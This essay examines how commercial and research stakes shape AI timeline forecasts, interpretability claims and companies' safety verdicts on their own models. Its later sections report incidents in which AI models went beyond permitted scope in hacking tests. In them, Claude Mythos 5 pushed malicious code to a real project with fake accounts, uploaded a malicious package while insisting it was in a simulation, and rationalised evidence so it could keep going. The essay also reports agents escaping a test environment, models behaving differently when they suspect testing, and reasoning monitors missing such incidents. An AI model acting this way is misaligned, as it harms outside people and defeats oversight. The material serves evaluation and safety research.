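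Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, so he had a stake in its success when he made both forecasts. AI models improved a great deal between the two, so new evidence is the more likely reason for the change. He was also running DeepMind in December 2018, when VentureBeat reported his view that AGI was nowhere close, so a stake in AI doesn't always lead to a forecast of early AGI. The comparison with 2018 is weaker, however, because DeepMind was not yet competing to sell chatbots and had less to gain from predicting an early date.

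Legg gives a slightly earlier date than Hassabis. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026) reports that he calls the 65% figure provisional. "Minimal AGI" is a lower bar than a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, so the two men may expect the same future. Both give far earlier dates than the median expert in the LEAP survey, who expected AGI in 2050 if it arrived this century.

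Google DeepMind has also given two different accounts of how much AI is speeding up its own research. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) describes a report in which the company found no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. The company's internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment.

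The next month, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu told an interviewer that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in Google DeepMind's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). The article identifies him as the lab's chief.

The two statements may be compatible. AI could help a lab release models more often without making each year's progress larger, and the lab's use of AI may have changed between the two statements. But each statement also suits its audience. Regulators worry about AI that improves itself, so a report that finds little of it reassures them, while customers and investors like to hear that a lab is speeding up. The report is the better evidence because it gives measurements that could have contradicted its finding.

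The share of a company's code that AI writes is weak evidence about timelines. AI was writing 75% of Google's new code by April 2026, but six months later the company still could not find a significant effect on its rate of progress.

### "The AI Timelines Scam"

The best-known argument that money pushes AI forecasts early comes from Jessica Taylor's essay *The AI Timelines Scam*, published in 2019, several years before ChatGPT. Taylor argued that people who promise quick results attract more funding, so the forecasts that the public hears will tend to be too early. One of Taylor's examples was the neuroscientist Henry Markram, who said in 2009 that a simulated human brain was ten years away. The European Union later funded the Human Brain Project with €1.3 billion, but there was still no simulated human brain in 2019.

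Taylor also gave the example of Japan's Fifth Generation project, which began in 1982, spent about $400 million on a new kind of computer for AI and is widely considered a failure. Taylor compared it to the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when American officials exaggerated the number of Soviet missiles and used the figure to justify building more of their own. Similarly, an AI developer can say that a rival is close to AGI and that the developer must therefore get there first.

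Taylor also thought the field discouraged criticism. When Gary Marcus listed the weaknesses of neural networks, LeCun and others told him to offer a practical alternative. Taylor objected that a critic can be right about a method's limits without having a better one. If only people with a rival plan may criticise, every critic has to promise a different route to AGI, and nobody can simply say AGI is far away.

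Taylor argued that these pressures work whether or not the people involved are aware of them, so the essay's argument does not depend on anyone lying. Many readers nevertheless felt that the word "scam" implied deliberate deception.

The replies mostly accepted that companies have a motive but said that others have motives too. One commenter pointed out that universities and think tanks sell advice, which is worth more when a technology seems both promising and dangerous. Others thought that most AI researchers had reasons to give late dates. They said that many researchers remembered the "AI winters", when funding collapsed after the field had promised too much, and that a late date made a researcher sound responsible. Researchers could also attract funding without raising awkward questions about safety by saying that AGI was far away but more limited AI would be very useful.

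The blogger Scott Alexander objected that he could imagine an equally persuasive essay about bias towards late dates. Taylor answered that such an essay would have been weaker, just as one side in a court case usually has the better argument even though both can always say something. Neither measured the pressures towards early or late dates, so the exchange did not settle which were stronger.

Alexander also warned that a forecaster's bias does not make the opposite forecast true. Suppose a chief executive would announce an early date 95% of the time if it were right and 80% of the time if it were wrong. Someone who thought the early date 50% likely should raise that only to about 54% after hearing the announcement. The executive's stake makes the forecast nearly worthless as evidence, but it is not a reason to go below 50%.

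Six years after the essay appeared, one commenter returned to the discussion and admitted having been "way too bearish" about AI's practical and economic effects. The commenter now thought that the people promoting AI in 2019 had been right about the direction, "whatever their incentives", though perhaps wrong to call what was coming AGI. Taylor had cited a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected AGI within ten years, or by 2029. The executives may still prove wrong about that, but they were right to expect far more from AI than most people did at the time.

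### Forecasters with other stakes

*AI 2027*, a scenario written by people who don't sell AI models, forecast superhuman AI about as early as any chief executive did, so incentives alone don't explain early dates. In *50*, an interview on the AXRP podcast, co-author Eli Lifland says 2027 was the lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate when the team began writing in early 2024. His median had moved later by the time they published in 2025. They kept the year because everyone on the team still considered it one of the most likely, and moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work.

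The year a forecaster considers most likely can be well before their median estimate. Someone might give 2027 a 15% chance, more than any other single year, and still think AGI will probably arrive after 2030. A reader who sees only the title would think the forecast is much bolder than it is.

*AI 2027*'s authors have since said that their timelines are longer again. internetofbugs, in *Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion*, complains that they "just move the timeline" whenever they are wrong. This criticism would be fair if they kept postponing the date forever. But they announced a later date before the year in their title arrived, even though doing so hurts their reputation, which is tied to that year. Anthropic, whose date was just as early, had not revised it when Greenblatt wrote.

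Part of the scenario can also be checked. It had AI making progress in AI software 1.5 times as fast by early 2026. METR's estimate for Anthropic's researchers is higher, but faster researchers don't produce equally fast progress if they have to wait for computing power to run their experiments. Google DeepMind's report suggests that the effect there was smaller than in the scenario.

Greenblatt has different stakes. He works on AI safety and gives a roughly 20% chance that AI will take over the world within ten years, so early dates would make his work seem more urgent. Yet he marked down Amodei's forecast, and in October 2025 his median date for when the leading AI company would fully automate research engineering was around the start of 2032.

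In 2025 Ege Erdil, one of the founders of Mechanize, gave a median of about 20 years until AI could do all remote work. He put more weight on how slowly AI's economic impact was growing than on AI's test scores. His forecast also goes against the idea that forecasts simply follow commercial incentives, since Mechanize's business is automating work and one would expect its founders to promise that soon. A critic could argue that a company that automates jobs one by one has more to sell if the process takes decades, but could just as easily have found a motive for an early date.

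These cases show that a stake in AI doesn't determine a person's forecast. But they were not a random sample, and the people in them are well known partly because their opinions are surprising for someone in their position, so the cases can't show how strongly a stake influences forecasts on average.

### Incentive, selection and knowledge

Company heads have been right about the direction of progress more often than most experts, probably because they know more. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a careers charity, says that they see the next generation of models first and have been among the most accurate about recent progress, though too optimistic. Published AI researchers have instead underestimated progress. In 2022 they expected AI to write simple Python code in about 2027, but it could do so by 2023 or 2024. They overestimated the time needed by a factor of about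 three. Amodei underestimated by a similar factor when he allowed three to six months for something that took well over a year. The tasks were different, so the comparison is only rough.

Amodei's date was too early even though he knew better than any outsider how little of Anthropic's code Claude was writing in March 2025, so knowledge does not explain the error. Selection probably explains part of it. Amodei recalls that in 2019 and 2020, when some models cost only $1,000 to train, he and his future Anthropic co-founders already expected AI to keep improving with more computing power and data. If he remembers correctly, the belief came before the company, though he was already working at OpenAI, which was developing language models.

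Forecasters are also selected after the fact. People ask Amodei and Hassabis for forecasts because their companies succeeded, and the companies succeeded partly because AI improved quickly. In 2009, a list of leaders with bold plans for machine intelligence might have included Markram. Anyone who looks only at today's leading companies will overestimate how much their heads knew, because that sample excludes people who were equally confident but wrong.

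The evidence that incentives influence what company heads say is strongest when they describe something that has already happened. Amodei's "absolutely true" and Kavukcuoglu's remark about self-improvement were both more favourable than the most careful figures available from their own companies. The evidence is much weaker for dates still in the future. Hassabis moved from "nowhere close" to two or three years although he had a stake in DeepMind's success throughout, and Erdil expects a long wait for what his company is trying to sell. Incentives may well have made some of the forecast dates earlier. But Amodei's coding forecast is the only one in the table whose error can be measured so far, and a single error of about a year could also be ordinary overconfidence.

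## Safety researchers testing their own methods

Safety researchers usually run the first tests of methods they invent and publish the results, much as the inventor of a therapy might run its first trial. Outsiders can often retest a safety method within weeks, whereas they may have to wait years to score a chief executive's forecast. These retests can also be easier to interpret than retests of a therapy, which depends on the person who delivers it. A program does the same thing whoever runs it, so a team that reruns someone else's code on the same data is less likely to get a worse result through lack of skill, although some methods still need careful tuning.

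### Weak baselines

A new machine learning method can beat an older one simply because its inventors spent months improving their own method and only an afternoon tuning the older one.

In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) measured how common this is in a field outside AI safety. They looked for every paper that both used machine learning to solve equations from fluid mechanics and compared its speed with a standard solver's. They left out one popular method because researchers already knew it was slower.

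Of the 82 papers they found, 76 reported that machine learning did better than the baseline, four that it did worse and two that the results were similar or mixed. Of those 76, 60 (79%) used a weak baseline, two may have done so and 14 made a fair comparison.

One of two common mistakes that McGreivy and Hakim describe is to compare a fast, rough answer with a slow, precise one. Suppose a standard solver takes 512 seconds to calculate a two-dimensional flow to within 0.05%, while a new method takes one second and gets within 3%. The standard solver can also give a rougher answer in less time. Making its grid eight times coarser in both directions and its time steps eight times longer cuts its work by a factor of 8 × 8 × 8 = 512. If that answer is also within 3%, the two methods are equally fast, and the new method's apparent 512-fold speedup comes entirely from the difference in precision.

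The second mistake is to compare the new method with an inefficient solver when much faster ones exist. McGreivy and Hakim reran ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard solver outperformed the new method in seven. One highly cited paper had reported a method 24 times faster than a standard solver that used 100 grid points, but a more efficient solver with 13 points outperformed that method. The ten papers were mostly well known and on simpler problems, so seven in ten is not an estimate for the whole field.

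Researchers can make these mistakes without preferring any result. Choosing the fastest solver for an equation takes expertise that someone who has spent years on neural networks may not have. But three of the papers reported a comparison with a weaker baseline in the abstract and left a comparison with a stronger baseline to the results or appendix. These researchers knew about the better solver, so ignorance can't explain which comparison they put in the abstract. The fair comparisons also tended to show smaller improvements, so the most impressive results tended to be the least reliable.

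### Defences that failed under retest

A safety method often has to withstand an opponent, so its inventors have to test it by trying to break it, but they have less reason than anyone else to keep trying.

Image classifiers are the best-documented example. A change too small for a person to see can make a classifier mislabel a picture, and researchers have published many defences against this. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye et al., 2018) examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on the same effect, which made them look stronger than they were.

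Two years later, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues retested 13 newer defences from leading conferences and got past all of them. Testing a defence with attacks designed against it was standard practice by then, and the inventors of all 13 had tried to do so. In therapy trials, the allegiance effect disappeared when someone checked how therapists delivered the treatment. Here the inventors did the stricter check themselves and still overrated their defences.

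The retests are stronger evidence than a second team's disappointing trial of a therapy, because the therapy's inventor can answer that the team delivered it badly. A retester who runs a defence correctly and breaks it has shown that its inventor was wrong to think it secure. The inventors knew their own defences better than anyone, but this knowledge didn't make their judgement more accurate.

It is harder to tell whether the inventors were biased. Tramèr and colleagues found that each defence needed its own carefully designed attack, so an honest inventor could easily miss the right one. Publishing only the defences that pass their inventors' tests makes such misses look more common. Suppose researchers invent 100 defences, of which ten work. They test them all honestly, but 20% of the faulty ones pass. They then publish the ten that work and 18 that don't. A more skilful attacker would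 break 18 of the 28 published defences, or 64%, even though nobody was biased.

Researchers who retest defences also have a stake in the result, because a paper that breaks 13 defences gets more attention than one that confirms them. Tramèr and colleagues chose their 13 to illustrate a variety of strategies, not at random, so their 100% failure rate may be too high for defences in general. The 2018 figure of seven out of nine is a better guide because Athalye and colleagues took one type of defence from one conference, which left them less room to pick easy targets.

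In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that most of the methods they tested for removing hazardous knowledge from language models seem only to hide it.

### Google DeepMind gives up on its own tool

Some safety researchers have published evidence against a method they had bet on. The best-known case concerns the *sparse autoencoder*, a tool used in *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a neural network.

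A language model turns each word or part of a word in a text into long lists of numbers called *activations*. Anthropic (2023) argued that a single one of these numbers, or *neuron*, is not "a natural unit for human understanding", because many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things. In one image model, for example, the same neuron responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. This makes it hard to study activations in the simplest way, by working out what each neuron stands for.

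The leading explanation was *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neuron values. For example, a network with two neurons could represent three concepts.

| Concept | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 |
| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Dog | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A value of −0.5 on the first neuron could mean a car or a dog. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the activations as a longer list of *features*, most of which are zero. Ideally it would learn three features here and rewrite (−0.5, 0.87) as one unit of "car" and nothing else.

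In general, it approximates the activations *x* as a sum *x̂* = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …, where each *d* is a fixed combination of neuron values and each *f* is the strength of that feature, which is never negative. In the basic version, training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

The first part is the approximation error. The second part penalises the network for using many features at once, and λ sets how heavy the penalty is. The formula doesn't require a feature to match a human concept, so researchers have to check that afterwards, usually by reading the texts that activate the feature most.

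Google DeepMind's interpretability team had bet heavily on sparse autoencoders. In an early progress report, Google DeepMind listed the team's two main goals as scaling them to larger models and studying them further. The team also invented an improved version, and *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, presented it as a clear advance on earlier training methods.

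In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that sparse autoencoders had failed a practical test. The task was to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that the detector had not seen in training. One might expect sparse autoencoders to do well, because a feature that really represented harmful intent should respond to it even in unfamiliar wording.

The baseline was a *linear probe*, which compares a weighted sum of the model's activations with a threshold. It learns the weights from examples that people have labelled as harmful or harmless. The probe took little compute and outperformed the sparse autoencoders. After this and related work, the team cut back its basic research on sparse autoencoders. Seven of the eight inventors of the improved sparse autoencoder co-wrote the negative report.

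*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experience with other tasks, such as finding misleading patterns in a dataset. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) looked promising at first, but simple methods did about as well. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers recall that they were repeatedly misled by good early results and that the advantage disappeared once they tried hard to find a strong baseline. They also admit that they "really wanted SAEs to win".

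This is unusually direct evidence of how allegiance could affect a result. The researchers' first comparisons matched their preference, and if they had stopped there, they would have published a positive result in good faith. Kantamneni and colleagues also remark that surprisingly few negative results about sparse autoencoders had appeared. We would expect this if other teams had stopped early or left disappointing results unpublished.

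Other researchers have found further problems. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that several interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans seemed to show a dead salmon responding to photographs of people.

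The Google DeepMind team changed its opinion before its research bet. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) describes a wider move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" of networks towards work on specific safety problems with measurable progress. Someone whose stake controlled their judgement would have defended sparse autoencoders instead. But giving up sparse autoencoders was probably easier for the team than giving up world models would be for LeCun, whose company depends on them. The team could continue to study the same models with other tools.

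### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team kept using sparse autoencoders for longer. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) still called them "a valuable tool". This doesn't contradict Google DeepMind's result, because a linear probe can find only what someone has already labelled, while a sparse autoencoder's list of features may help researchers notice something they had not thought to look for. Kantamneni and colleagues also accept that sparse autoencoders may be useful for other tasks.

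Anthropic's researchers have also reported weaknesses in such features. The May edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that both seemed to represent the colour green. Suppressing one made the model say that grass was red, but suppressing the other did not change the answer, because that feature mostly represented web colour codes.

The researchers then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features and asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to guess which feature in each group would change a model's answer. Random guessing would score 0.5 on average, and a perfect score is 0.

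| Information about each feature | Score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| The same, plus the words it makes more likely | 0.446 |
| Texts that activate it most, plus the later features it affects | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The usual way of labelling features was hardly better than chance at predicting what the features do in these deliberately difficult cases. The researchers published this finding with their own partial solution. Admitting a flaw in a tool is easier when the same article can offer an improvement, and Google DeepMind's negative report did not offer one.

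In December 2026 the team announced a larger change. It now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team had long aimed to explain completely how neural networks work, but Lindsey writes that this has proven difficult, while translating a model's internal activity into text is proving more manageable. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

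The need for these tools had also grown. According to Lindsey, Anthropic's newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading what a model writes may reveal less about what it is doing. Several incidents in which AI systems attacked real computers or tried to hide forbidden actions had created demand for investigations.

Both teams therefore moved away from full explanation within about a year of each other. They may have responded to the same disappointing evidence. But they also work for companies that sell AI models and need ways to monitor them, so a change in what their employers wanted could have led to the same move. Because the teams read each other's work, their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent conclusions would be.

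### Are single neurons understandable?

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because they thought single neurons were too confusing to study, a view some now dispute. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons in modern models are understandable after all. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and estimates that in one language model roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive or negative activations, taken separately) have one main job.

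| Source | Model | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Small language model with one layer | The typical neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability |
| Cammarata's project at OpenAI, 2023 | Language model | About 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure |
| Cammarata, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | About 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood |

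The models and tools had improved in the meantime, but the three measures also differ. Cammarata counts a neuron as having one main function even if it also has minor related ones. For example, a neuron that began by detecting the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain those letters. A stricter judge could count that as two functions. A scorer's preference could therefore affect the result, as with the psychopathy scale in the forensic experiment. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage depends on what counts as one thing.

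Other evidence depends less on judging what a neuron means. Before the essay appeared, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had found that neurons describe a model as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. Cammarata's colleagues then published a technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in part of a language model, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

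They also had AI agents write short descriptions of what neurons do. Another model could use these descriptions to tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate a neuron. However, this test was easy because the comparison passages were random text. A description such as "Colorado" would distinguish an article about Denver from a cake recipe even if the neuron responded to every American state. Tigges and colleagues also used harder tests, and they agree that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

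Anthropic argued in 2023 that neurons were the wrong unit to study, but in November 2026 it published results more favourable to neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% of cases or fewer.

This is compatible with what Anthropic wrote in 2023, which addressed a different question. Anthropic's objection was that a neuron responds to different things on different occasions, whereas Shone and Dunlap asked what it contributes on a single occasion. One of their neurons activates on two unrelated topics, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and John the Evangelist, but in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely.

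Shone and Dunlap's results on practical uses were less favourable. In the second part of their work, they report that neurons are usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Sparse autoencoders had also done worse than a similar baseline at Google DeepMind. But neurons need no extra training or labels, and they detected harmful text better than a keyword search.

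An outside retest produced evidence for both sides. Goodfire's 92.2% came from a single model, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 models and measured how many neurons each needed to keep the rise in error to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each word or part of a word fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, which supports the idea that larger models are sparser. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, and a person trying to follow the model's calculation would have about 20 times as many to read.

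The retest also found that Goodfire had left out a part of the model that is always active. With that part included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, compared with about 8% in Goodfire's count. If all the neurons were ranked together, 12% would have been enough.

The retest's title claims more than its evidence supports. The retest measured how many neurons a model needs, while Cammarata's 90% figure concerns how many neurons have one main job. inneratom-ai plans to test Cammarata's claim in a later study. Retesters can also be tempted to overstate their results, because a reply to a widely read essay attracts more readers if it contradicts the essay.

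### Do opinions follow tools?

The people who built sparse autoencoders no longer promote them, and the people who first described superposition no longer believe in it, so researchers do not simply defend their tools.

| Researchers | Earlier work | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's team | Improved sparse autoencoders | Cut back basic research on them |
| Goodfire | Trained a sparse autoencoder on Meta's Llama 3 | Neurons can be studied directly |
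| Cammarata | Helped to find the circuit that introduced superposition | The field misread this evidence |
| Anthropic | Argued that neurons are not a natural unit | Two of its researchers find neurons easier to interpret than earlier work assumed |

Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* describes the company's earlier tool as a state-of-the-art sparse autoencoder, so the company was not defending its own earlier work when it argued for neurons. Cammarata says the old evidence for superposition had been personally convincing, and now calls it an error. The change at Anthropic is less clear. Shone and Dunlap, who defended neurons in 2026, did not lead the 2023 work, and others at the company were using sparse autoencoders a few months before that defence. Anthropic may therefore have published a new view without any of its researchers changing their minds.

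These researchers may now be just as attached to their new tools. Goodfire released an online atlas of neurons with its paper, so its staff have a reason to hope that neurons remain a popular subject. Cammarata spent many months studying neurons before announcing that they were understandable, but this order of events doesn't show whether early results justified the effort or the effort made the results look better.

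All of these groups also kept their larger bet that looking inside neural networks will help make AI safe. Cammarata rejects the evidence that led much of the field to sparse autoencoders, but concludes that the outlook for interpretability may be far better than people had feared. Google DeepMind and Anthropic lowered their ambitions but still expect interpretability to be useful. They may be right, but a researcher who can switch to another tool in the same field has much less to lose from a negative result than one whose whole field is in doubt. People who stop believing in interpretability may also leave the field. Those who remain would then mostly be optimists, even if they all reported their results honestly.

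## AI companies judging the safety of their own models

Google DeepMind's researchers could drop sparse autoencoders and move to another tool, but a company that finds its newest model unsafe may lose months of sales. If the prospect of lost sales influences a company's safety judgements, we would expect the company to describe its own model more favourably than an outsider who examines the same model. Testing this requires *matched pairs*, meaning a developer's verdict and an outsider's verdict on the same model. Few such pairs exist, and most are for Anthropic's models.

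### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on the other's released models, with some external safeguards relaxed. OpenAI (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

| Area | Question | OpenAI's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction hierarchy | Does the model keep to its developer's instructions when a user contradicts them? | Claude slightly ahead of o3 and well ahead of the other OpenAI models |
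| Jailbreaking | Can unusual prompts undo the safety training? | Claude behind o3 and o4-mini |
| Hallucination | Does the model invent facts? | Claude refused up to 70% of questions; o3 and o4-mini refused less but invented more |
| Scheming | Does the model deceive people or work against them in secret? | o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 did best |

Anthropic tested how readily OpenAI's models and its own flattered users, helped with misuse, sabotaged work or tried to preserve themselves. An online summary of its report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, says that o3 did better than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on most measures. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did worse than comparable Claude models, particularly in agreeing to harmful requests. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) gives the example of detailed instructions for making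 drugs.

Anthropic rated a rival's model above one of its own, and OpenAI reported that Claude was ahead in one area and level in another. If each company's tests favoured its own models, Anthropic should have put Claude first and OpenAI o3.

The way companies write their tests may have hidden some bias, though. For the test in which users contradict the developer, OpenAI's testers had searched for prompts that defeated particular OpenAI models, and the company then gave the same prompts to Claude. Such prompts may not work as well on other models, so Claude had an advantage, as OpenAI acknowledges. A company's internal tests can therefore be hardest on its own models even if the company is inclined to think well of them.

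Neither company risked much. Both had agreed to the exercise, and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 before the results came out, so most of the criticism concerned models it was already replacing. Each company also knew the other was about to publish a report on it, which gave both a reason to be polite.

OpenAI's commentary was more favourable to its models than Anthropic's test results were. It called the good results for its reasoning models "external validation" of its internal findings, and said that the weaknesses matched its existing research priorities and that GPT-5 had improved. It did not list overrating a model among its lessons. That may be accurate, because if OpenAI's own tests had already found the same faults, it would have had nothing to correct.

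### Claude Mythos 5 attacks a real project

The second comparison involves Claude Mythos 5, which did something its developer, Anthropic, had not expected. Before releasing the model, Anthropic judged that its behaviour was roughly comparable to that of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, and that the overall risk from *misalignment* (a model not reliably acting as its developers intend) was low.

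In late July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, gave Mythos 5 and six other models hacking exercises on simulated networks. AISI deliberately left the internet connected and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that models went beyond the permitted scope in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those were among Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%), and the other was among the 35 runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3%).

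In the worst run, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. It then mistook an unrelated developer's software project for part of the exercise, submitted malicious code to it and used fake accounts to press for approval. The developer never accepted the code.

Anthropic's verdict before release was clearly too favourable. The company had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. But AISI was surprised too. Cyber Daily quotes it as saying the behaviour was "to an extent and severity we did not anticipate", and it would probably not have left the internet connected if it had expected an attack. AISI has no model to sell, so the failure to foresee the attack can be explained without commercial motives.

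Anthropic's judgement is easier to compare with an outside one for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic wrote that the model appeared to be its "best-aligned" release to date. In one test, UK AISI checked whether models would continue sabotage that was already under way. Mythos Preview actively continued it in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for the older Claude Opus 4.6 and 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But it almost never refused to help with safety research, whereas AISI had often seen models refuse in earlier rounds. The two judgements are compatible if Mythos Preview was better on average but worse on the sabotage test, and AISI advises caution about the results.

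### Anthropic changes its explanation

Anthropic was most lenient towards its models just after something had gone wrong. On July 30, days before AISI's first report, it disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during the company's own hacking exercises. A mistake had left the internet connected, although the instructions said there was no access. Anthropic called the incidents closer to "operational failures" and said that Claude seemed to have taken its targets for part of a simulation. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a letter in which the company told Congress that the incidents were a "consequence of the misconfiguration" and not "evidence of misaligned goals". Anthropic later walked the letter back.

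In September, Anthropic withdrew its July explanation after a closer study. In the most serious of the three incidents, Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic restarted the model from points in the record of that run and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the environment was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous.

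Anthropic also showed individual pieces of the evidence to fresh copies of Mythos 5 without the rest of the run. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. The company concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in a biased way to justify carrying on. Anthropic added that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said.

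Anthropic attributes the error in its first explanation to wanting to disclose the incidents quickly. Haste makes errors more likely, but it doesn't explain why this one favoured the company. AISI faced a similar question about its own incident a few days later, and Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute was not yet sure when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world. The incidents were different, but the contrast between the two responses is the clearest sign in any of these cases that a developer favoured its own model.

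Anthropic's staff may also have misjudged the incident because the model's written reasoning convinced them that nothing real was at risk. Anthropic later tested automated monitors that read a model's reasoning, and found that they would have missed the same incident for that reason. The monitors had no financial stake in the company, so self-interest can't explain their error.

### The two October reports

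On October 23, AISI and Anthropic both published detailed studies of what Mythos 5 did in the July test. AISI built simulated copies of the exercise and questioned the model about them, while Anthropic focused on the records of the nine runs.

| Point | AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Seriousness | A serious incident | About as serious as Mythos 5's earlier upload of a malicious package |
| Comparison with other models | Mythos 5 was the most aggressive | Mythos 5 was the most aggressive |
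| Effect on outsiders | No real-world harm | Actions "impacted real people and organizations" |
| Why newer Claude models attack less | Perhaps because they recognise a test | Perhaps because their training improved |

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) is at least as critical of Mythos 5 as UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). AISI describes the effect on outsiders more mildly than Anthropic does. Both descriptions can be true, since an attack can take up people's time without doing lasting damage. But AISI also had a reason to stress that nothing bad came of the attack, because its test had let the model reach these people.

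Interpretations differ most over the newer models, which Anthropic now wants to sell. Their lower rates of harmful action could mean that training has improved, in which case the company deserves credit and its customers can relax, or that the models behave only when they suspect a test, in which case the rates are weak evidence of how they act in ordinary use. Anthropic suggested the more favourable explanation, but only as a possibility. In its September study, it had already reported that newer models took severely harmful actions in roughly 30% of simulated replications, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, and the company warned against assuming that they would behave the same way in the real world.

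In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model writes that everything is simulated, which is the opposite of what Anthropic's July explanation did. They also found similar results in other companies' models, which makes it harder to blame the incident on Anthropic's training alone.

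AISI is not a neutral judge either, because it ran the test and blaming the model takes some of the blame off the institute. But it did admit that it played a large part in what happened. Some exercises could only be solved through a network that the instructions prohibited models from using, and AISI accepted that this pushed them towards breaking rules. Mythos 5 tried to use the prohibited network in seven of the ten runs where it received such an exercise.

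AISI also depends on companies to give it models before release. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September without sending it to the institute, the first time it had done so. AISI therefore made no pre-release judgement to compare with Anthropic's own.

### Who or what was to blame at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Outsiders faced the same choice between blaming the model and blaming its surroundings. McKerchar, of the security firm Sophos, called it more of a "containment story" than an attacker story, and argued that the outcome of such attacks still depends on basic computer security. A week later, McKerchar drew the same lesson from Anthropic's three incidents. LeCun, as noted earlier, blamed badly designed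 sandboxes.

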